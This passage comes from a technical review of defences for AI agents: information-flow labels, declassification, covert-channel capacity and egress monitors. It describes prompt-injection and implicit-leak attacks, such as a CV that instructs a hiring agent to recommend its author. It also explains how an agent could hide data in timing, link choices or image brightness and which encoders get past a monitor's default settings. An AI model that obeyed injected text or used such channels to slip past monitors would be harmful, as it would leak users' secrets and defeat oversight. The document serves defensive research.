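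SPA also treats the display as a sink. If the policy doesn't allow an item there, SPA replaces it with a mark and shows the rest. This is better than assuming that replies have no consequences, but whoever writes the display policy still has to know that the chat window might load images.

Unlike CaMeLoT, SPA doesn't let the planning model try again after the checker rejects a plan. Girrens and Wang worry that a model could otherwise keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed. The concern is reasonable if the policy has gaps, since repeated attempts are a good way to find them. But if the policy is sound, a repaired plan that passes is as safe as any other, and forbidding repairs only means that the agent completes fewer tasks.

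On AgentDojo, SPA with the small model GPT-5.4 nano completed 53.0% of tasks without the label checks and 29.0% with them. The checker rejected more than half of all runs, typically because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required more trustworthy data. The checks reduced the number of successful attacks from four out of 949 (0.4%) to zero.

That comparison somewhat understates the labels' value. AgentDojo's attacks mostly aim to make an agent take extra steps, which fixing the plan in advance already prevents. They rarely supply a false value for a step the user wanted, as the invoice does. All four successes came from the banking tasks, where false values matter most. Girrens and Wang also built a version of the benchmark with tasks that run over several requests, where the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. They acknowledge that their attacks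 are only a weak test of delayed injection.

SPA assumes that its labels and tool policies are correct. If a policy is wrong, for example because it describes a sink incorrectly, SPA can allow an unsafe flow even though it checks the plan early.

### FlowSeal and requests without an injection

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider who talks openly to someone's AI assistant, hides no instructions, and presents a request for private data as ordinary shared work. In one test, the outsider asks the assistant to tidy up a page that mixes true and invented facts about a person. The assistant deletes the invented ones. It has written nothing private, but the outsider can read the page and learn which facts are true.

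This is an implicit flow. It revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the assistant's only protection was a prompt describing a strict consent procedure. The assistant did not treat the job as a request for information, so it never started the procedure.

FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues propose, puts code between the assistant and its tools. Private records carry labels based on who owns them, which the code can take from email headers or document access lists. Once the assistant has read such a record, the code blocks anything the assistant tries to write or share with a recipient the owner hasn't approved, unless a separate language model judges the text safe. That model receives only the private records and the proposed text, not the conversation, so the outsider's cover story is less likely to influence it.

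In the tests, the assistant with FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items, depending on the attack, and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. With the best of the other defences, it completed 75.9% but leaked far more. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, the tidying-up request revealed 34.7% of sensitive items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal.

Shim and colleagues prove that private data can reach an unapproved recipient only if the separate model makes a mistake. They tested how much this protection depends on the model by replacing it with fixed answers and repeating one of the shared-work attacks.

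| Verdict on proposed text | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always blocked | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allowed | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The labels alone either made the assistant useless or let a quarter of the data out. Almost all of FlowSeal's value therefore depends on a language model's judgement, although that model handles a narrower question than the assistant does. Its main weakness is paraphrase. The "always blocked" row is a worst case, because the owners in these tests ignored every request for permission.

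In another test, where the owners granted every request, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records they were willing to share, while the other defences tested delivered between 61% and 86%. The assistant asked for permission less often under FlowSeal. This would annoy someone who wants an assistant to share things on their behalf.

In the FIDES design that Costa and colleagues describe, ordinary code checks every tool call. Shim and colleagues contradict this, writing that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would expose FIDES to the same confusion. FIDES did let injections through when Costa and colleagues deliberately turned the code's checks off for an experiment.

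Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model and did not test FlowSeal on AgentDojo, so nobody can compare its figures directly with those of FIDES or SPA. FlowSeal also has a version of the sink problem. Its code examines what the assistant writes or shares, but it runs tools classed as reads and scans only what they return. A read from an untrusted app sends that app a query, as OpenAI recognises in its grading of connected apps, so a defender using FlowSeal would need to class such reads as shares.

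### Label creep

Joining labels can only make them more restrictive. Microsoft says of FIDES that once an untrusted bug report enters the context, everything afterwards is untrusted unless someone removes the report. This spread of restrictive labels is known as label creep, and it can keep a system safe mainly by preventing it from doing anything.

This problem affects agents more than conventional programs. In a conventional program, an analyst can often see which inputs affected which outputs. A language model reads its whole context at once, so to be safe, the tracking software has to give each answer the combined label of everything in the context. Some researchers try to identify the messages that influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone. FIDES's variables and CaMeL's tags avoid the problem for data that the planning model doesn't need to read.

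Another possibility is to divide the work among several agents, so that one agent's private data does not restrict the rest. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much this could achieve. They simulated over 9,000 abstract tasks without a language model. Each task was a random network of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others.

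Some calls introduced a high-sensitivity label. An agent that received the label kept it for good and passed it on with any data it sent. The simulation compared several layouts for communication between the agents:

- In a mesh, every agent can contact every other agent directly.
- In a star, all data goes through a central coordinator.
- In a hierarchy, data goes up and down through managers.
- In a ring, each agent can contact only its two neighbours.

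There were also five random layouts and, for each task, an ideal layout that linked exactly the agents that needed one another's results. Gregory and colleagues defined utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduced the high label or ran under it. A layout's excess loss is its utility loss minus that of the ideal layout.

For tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, divided among five agents, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh did as well as the ideal layout. Across the nine fixed layouts, utility loss tended to fall as density (the fraction of possible direct links that exist) rose, with a correlation as strong as -0.96. In a sparse layout, data must pass through agents that have no use for it, and each of them picks up the data's label.

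The correlation is strong, but it covers only nine layouts. Because it is a rank correlation, it shows that denser layouts nearly always lost less, but not how much less, and the excess losses at four sensitive calls were fairly small. Someone also has to monitor the direct links, and their number rises from 10 in a mesh of five agents to 190 in a mesh of twenty.

Concentrating the sensitive calls in a few agents reduced the loss in every layout. A company could do this by giving all the banking to one agent. Using more agents also helped, because the labels in one agent's context did not spread to the others.

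A call that runs under a high label may still succeed, because the tool may be allowed to receive private data. The simulation therefore measures how far labels spread, and real agents could fail far fewer tasks than the spread suggests. Gregory and colleagues plan to repeat the measurements with real agents.

Even the ideal layout did not remove the loss. This follows almost directly from the simulation's rule that a label never comes off, but labels also never come off in any real system that only joins them. Gregory and colleagues conclude that better design can delay label creep but not prevent it, and that agents also need declassification, a deliberate and controlled way to lower a label.

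### Who may lower a label

It is hard to decide when to allow declassification. A user who asks an agent to email a contract to a lawyer wants the agent to send private data out. One of FIDES's policies permits this if the decision to send came from a context containing no untrusted data. Security researchers call this robust declassification, because an attacker could not have influenced the decision. Ordinary code can enforce the policy, but the policy no longer permits sending once the agent has read a stranger's email, which is when the user may most want an exception.

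Microsoft's version of FIDES lets developers turn a refused call into a request for the user's approval, which shows the tool's name and the label that caused the refusal. Microsoft calls these approvals coarse, but they appear only when data is about to cross a boundary, so users should see fewer of them than if the agent asked before every action. However, if label creep makes most of the agent's work look sensitive, the requests will multiply and people will stop reading them.

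FlowSeal gives the decision to a language model. Software could take a similar shortcut with integrity by marking a document as trusted when a classifier finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn against weakening the guarantee this way. The EchoLeak email got past such a classifier, so with this shortcut it would have entered Copilot's context as trusted text.

The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are a more promising compromise, because they limit what gets through without relying on anyone's judgement of the content. An attacker who controls an email may be able to control the answer to one question about it, but cannot fit an instruction or a web address into a single yes or no. A policy has to limit how many questions the agent may ask, because a long enough series of answers can spell out anything. FIDES did not use these restricted answers in the AgentDojo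 tests, so there is little evidence yet about how many more tasks they would let an agent complete.

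## Measuring what a permitted channel can still carry

A yes-or-no answer of the kind FIDES allows can carry at most one bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Defenders can also use bits to measure any other channel they have to leave open. Almost any such channel can leak something, so it is more useful to ask how much it can carry and how fast than whether it leaks.

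### Why some channel always remains

Suppose an agent sends a report to an outside client every evening, and trusted software determines every word. The agent can still decide whether to send the report, so a client who knows what a missing report means can learn one bit. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) treats this bit as the least that any defence can let through. But that minimum applies to each opportunity to send, so an agent that can send or stay silent once a minute could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four hours.

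A defender could remove even this signal by having other software send a fixed message on a fixed schedule. The client would then learn nothing from the agent and have no use for it. An agent that reports only to its own user avoids the problem in principle, but users tend to publish the code or send the letters it writes.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a similar conflict in databases that hold both secret and public data. A program that passes an update from the public side to the secret side needs an acknowledgement, because otherwise a crash could lose the update without anyone noticing. But the secret side can send information back by varying how long it takes to acknowledge. Blocking the acknowledgements closes this channel but makes the database unreliable. Moskowitz and Kang conclude that many practical systems can never fully eliminate covert channels.

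### Mutual information and capacity

Let *X* be what the sender puts into a channel and *Y* what the observer sees. The entropy of *X* is the observer's uncertainty about it beforehand, in bits:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the sender chooses *x*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Write *H*(*X* | *Y*) for the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen *Y*. The mutual information is the amount by which the observation reduced the uncertainty:

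*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

It is zero when *Y* reveals nothing about *X*, as noninterference requires for secret inputs. The channel capacity is the most that a sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each input:

*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*), over all choices of *p*(*x*)

This gives bits per use. For bits per second, the quantity to maximise is *I*(*X*;*Y*) divided by the average time a use takes. A defender can therefore reduce the capacity by adding noise or slowing the channel, but either may inconvenience honest users.

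Moskowitz and Kang show how much added noise can slow a system down. In their example, a database accepts an update only if every user agrees to it. A program with access to secrets can send one bit per update to a program without access by accepting or rejecting that program's updates. Suppose there are 15 users and the system makes each one reject 10% of updates at random. By their formulas, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per update to about 0.15, but a legitimate update then takes nearly five attempts on average.

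### Choosing among permitted options

If a sender has *N* options, its entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, so

*I*(*X*;*Y*) ≤ *H*(*X*) ≤ log₂ *N*

A free choice among 1,024 permitted web pages carries at most 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A series of *k* free choices among *N* pages carries at most *k* log₂ *N* bits, so 26 choices among 1,024 pages are enough to carry a 256-bit key.

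Cutting the allowlist from 1,024 pages to 32 only halves the information each choice can carry, and 52 requests would then be enough to leak the key. Halving the number of requests has the same effect. A defender who worries about this kind of leak should therefore limit how many choices an agent makes, as well as how many options it has.

*N* has to include everything the observer can distinguish. If an agent can write 100 characters of its own into a web address, choosing each from a set of 64, a single request can carry 600 bits. Web_fetch's ban on addresses that Claude makes up is therefore valuable, even though Claude's choice of links can still leak information. The timing of a request may add more.

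Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that an agent's ordinary web actions can reveal private context even when no request contains any private text. Their proposed defence fetches a fixed amount of material without using the private context, then lets the agent choose among the local copies. In their tests, this lowered an outsider's accuracy in reconstructing users' queries from 0.89 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect, but the remaining leak was still substantial.

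### The thresholds of 1985

In 1985 the US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria for computers that handle secret information. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sets out how fast a covert channel may be. (It uses the word "bandwidth" for what information theorists call capacity.)

The guideline classes a channel's bandwidth as high above 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as a common device could print them. The guideline treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, since removing them could slow the system too much. Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

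The times below come from dividing the size of the secret by the rate. A one-megabyte document contains 8 million bits.

| Rate in bits per second | Meaning in the guideline | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a one-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | High above this rate | 2.56 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 256 seconds | 93 days |
| 0.1 | Auditing recommended above this rate | about 43 minutes | 2.5 years |

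The limits protect long documents fairly well but barely protect keys. In the later government guide to covert channel analysis, Gligor notes that no specific policy justifies the figures of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and argues that a limit should depend on what the system protects. In one example, the system holds a collection of 10,000 satellite images of crops. An hour's leak at 10,000 bits per second would release less than 0.2% of the collection, so that rate could be tolerable. In another, a 64-bit key stays valid for an eight-hour session. The key would leak in under 11 minutes at 0.1 bits per second, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

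### Short secrets and long-running agents

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes from systems that fail only if information escapes fast enough. Agents often belong in both groups. A slow leak hardly matters for a large private codebase but matters a great deal for an access key, and a coding agent may be able to read both.

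Capacity can also mislead when the secret is short, because it measures a long-run rate. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate approaches zero as *n* grows, and the capacity is zero. Yet the first four bits arrive within 15 units. Moskowitz and Kang propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity, which defines tolerable leakage in terms of the message's length, the time it takes to send and how accurately it arrives.

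Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* reproduces NIST's control on covert channels, which requires an estimate of each channel's maximum bandwidth. For an agent, that figure is of little use unless we also know the size of the secrets and how long the agent will run. At 0.1 bits per second, an agent can leak about 259,000 bits in 30 days, enough for a thousand 256-bit keys.

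A defender can calculate a limit on the leak rate from a secret's lifetime. If a key has *k* bits and stays valid for *L* seconds, the leak rate has to stay well below *k*/*L* bits per second. For a 256-bit key that lasts 30 days, *k*/*L* is about one bit every 2.8 hours. The rate has to be well below this because an attacker who obtains 200 of the bits can, with enough computers, try all the possibilities for the other 56. Replacing the key every hour would raise the limit 720-fold, and keeping the key away from the agent removes the problem.

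Neither measure helps when the secret is a fact the agent needs for its work. Revealing whether a company is planning a merger takes only one bit, which no realistic rate limit can block. Gligor points out that an audit log generally cannot show what someone leaked through a covert channel, because the sender can encrypt the data first.

### A monitor with a capacity budget

Metere describes a reference monitor that tries to limit what an agent can hide in the messages it is allowed to send. An ordinary-looking message to a permitted recipient can pass both an allowlist and a password scanner while carrying hidden data. Metere designed the paper's tests and is affiliated with Enclawed, the company whose product they evaluate, so the results need independent confirmation.

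All outgoing text passes through one checkpoint, whose stages can allow a message, rewrite it, delay it or block it. The first stage removes carriers of hidden data that have no legitimate use, such as invisible characters. Human readers lose nothing, so this stage can run from the day of installation. Later stages look for credentials, estimate how much data might be hidden in a message, standardise its spacing and wording, and control when it is sent.

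The monitor also keeps a capacity budget for each destination, which refills at a set rate. Each suspicious message uses up some of the budget, depending on how much data the monitor estimates it could hide. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages to that destination. Administrators can use this to enforce a limit like the ones Gligor recommends, setting the refill rate by the length and lifetime of the secrets the agent handles. Metere deliberately makes the estimates high, but they depend on signs such as unusually random text, and data hidden in a choice between several normal sentences would probably show no such signs.

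Images and sound need different treatment because, in Metere's view, no classifier can reliably distinguish a real recording from data turned into audible tones. The monitor therefore slightly alters every image or sound file unless an approved program has signed it.

Metere tested the monitor with fifteen encoders, programs that hide random bits in text, message timing, images or sound. Each encoder has a decoder that tries to recover the bits afterwards. The residual leak is the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones. Mutual information is a better measure than the decoder's accuracy because a decoder that guesses will score slightly above or below 50% by chance and appear to have recovered some information.

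With every stage enforced, fourteen of the fifteen encoders got nothing through. The other one encodes data in the overall brightness of images, which the monitor cannot standardise completely without ruining them. The monitor instead rounds brightness to one of eight levels, which limits the leak to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. At that rate, 86 images could carry a 256-bit key, so the number of images an agent may send also needs a limit.

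The default settings are much weaker. Metere gives an average reduction of 60.2% for text channels, but almost no channel was near that average. Of the nine content channels listed, the default settings closed five completely and left four completely open. The monitor logged every attempt on those four, but by then the data had gone. Metere chose these settings so that the monitor would not damage legitimate messages on its first day. Full enforcement also reduces speed. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, and closing it required releasing messages at a constant pace.

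### Tested encoders and all possible encoders

Capacity is the maximum over everything a sender could do, so testing particular encoders gives only a lower bound. A result of zero for fourteen encoders therefore doesn't show that fourteen kinds of channel have zero capacity. A decoder can also miss information that is present, which makes the bound lower still. The log₂ *N* formula gives an upper bound, because it limits every encoding that uses the same set of distinguishable options. A defender who wants assurance needs an upper bound, but for free-form text *N* is enormous.

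Metere's results illustrate the gap. The image defence defeats the two encoders of its type that Metere tried, but he acknowledges that a slightly different one would get everything through. He left that encoder out of scope because blocking it too would damage the pictures more. He invites others to add encoders, which is the right way to improve such a benchmark but cannot turn it into a proof.

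A more basic limit is that rewriting can standardise a message's wording but must preserve its meaning for the message to be useful. If an agent can choose among 1,024 messages that mean different things, the choice still carries up to 10 bits after any amount of rephrasing. The measurements did not include the strongest rewriting stage, in which a language model rephrases the whole message. That stage also lets text through unchanged if the model is unavailable.

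The design also assumes that the attacker controls only the agent's behaviour, not the monitor, the computer it runs on or the programs that sign media. Everything the agent sends must go through a checkpoint, and whoever runs the agent has to add the checkpoint for images and sound. A schema request from a code editor would bypass the monitor because the agent never sends it as a message.

### Measuring influence through the model

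Mutual information can also help with label creep. If software could measure how much each part of a model's context influenced an answer, it could ignore the labels on the parts that had little influence. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *GIF* with a method they call Geometric Information Flow.

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, then calculates a probability for every possible next token. GIF takes one passage of the input, such as a stranger's email, and models the effect of adding small random changes *U* to the passage's numbers. The more the probabilities for the next token *Y* move, the more influence the passage has on that token. The measure of this influence is *I*(*U*;*Y*), the mutual information between the random changes and the token.

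Calculating this exactly would take far too long, so GIF replaces the model with a simpler channel that behaves almost identically for very small changes. The formula for that channel is

GIF = ½ log det(*I* + *τM*)

Here *τ* sets the size of the random changes, *I* is the identity matrix, and the matrix *M* describes how strongly a change in each direction moves the output probabilities. To reduce computation, the software uses an approximation that adds up the strengths in *M*, and it estimates this sum from a few random probes.

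In one example, a company's agent screens job applicants and obeys an instruction hidden in a CV to recommend its author at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest. A policy could treat this as a violation, since an applicant's text should not outweigh the company's criteria.

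These bits measure sensitivity to small random changes and depend on the size chosen for *τ*. They do not measure how much of the CV someone could reconstruct from the recommendation, so a defender cannot subtract them from a capacity budget like Metere's. In their experiments, Štorek and colleagues mostly use GIF to rank passages rather than rely on the raw scores.

A computer-checked proof shows that GIF can underestimate *I*(*U*;*Y*) only by an error that becomes negligible as *τ* shrinks. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly near the given input, and it covers only tiny changes around one prompt. An attacker usually wants to distinguish between quite different secrets, such as two possible passwords. GIF's guarantee does not extend to that case, so it is far weaker than noninterference.

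GIF detects prompt injections better than privacy leaks. Štorek and colleagues tested it on runs from six models, using the benchmarks' labels to mark which input tokens were injected or private. They checked how often a run that broke the policy scored higher than one that did not, where guessing would give 50%. With the 50 most influential tokens counted, the average was 91% and 92% on two prompt-injection benchmarks but only 75% on a privacy-leak benchmark. An earlier method based on the model's attention scores reached 84%, 76% and 57% on the same three benchmarks.

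Influence alone cannot show whether a flow is harmful, because users often want an agent to act on a stranger's text. Štorek and colleagues therefore pass the most influential passages to a second language model, which allows or denies the action. On the two injection benchmarks, showing this model only the most influential passage used about a third as many tokens as showing it the whole run, with roughly equal or better accuracy. The final decision still depends on a model's judgement, as in FlowSeal.

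GIF needs access to a model's internal calculations, which customers of closed models do not have. The team found that a small open model could stand in for a much larger one, changing a combined measure of detection accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. This makes the method far more practical, but the proof covers only the model that GIF analyses, so using a stand-in gives no guarantee about the model that produced the output.
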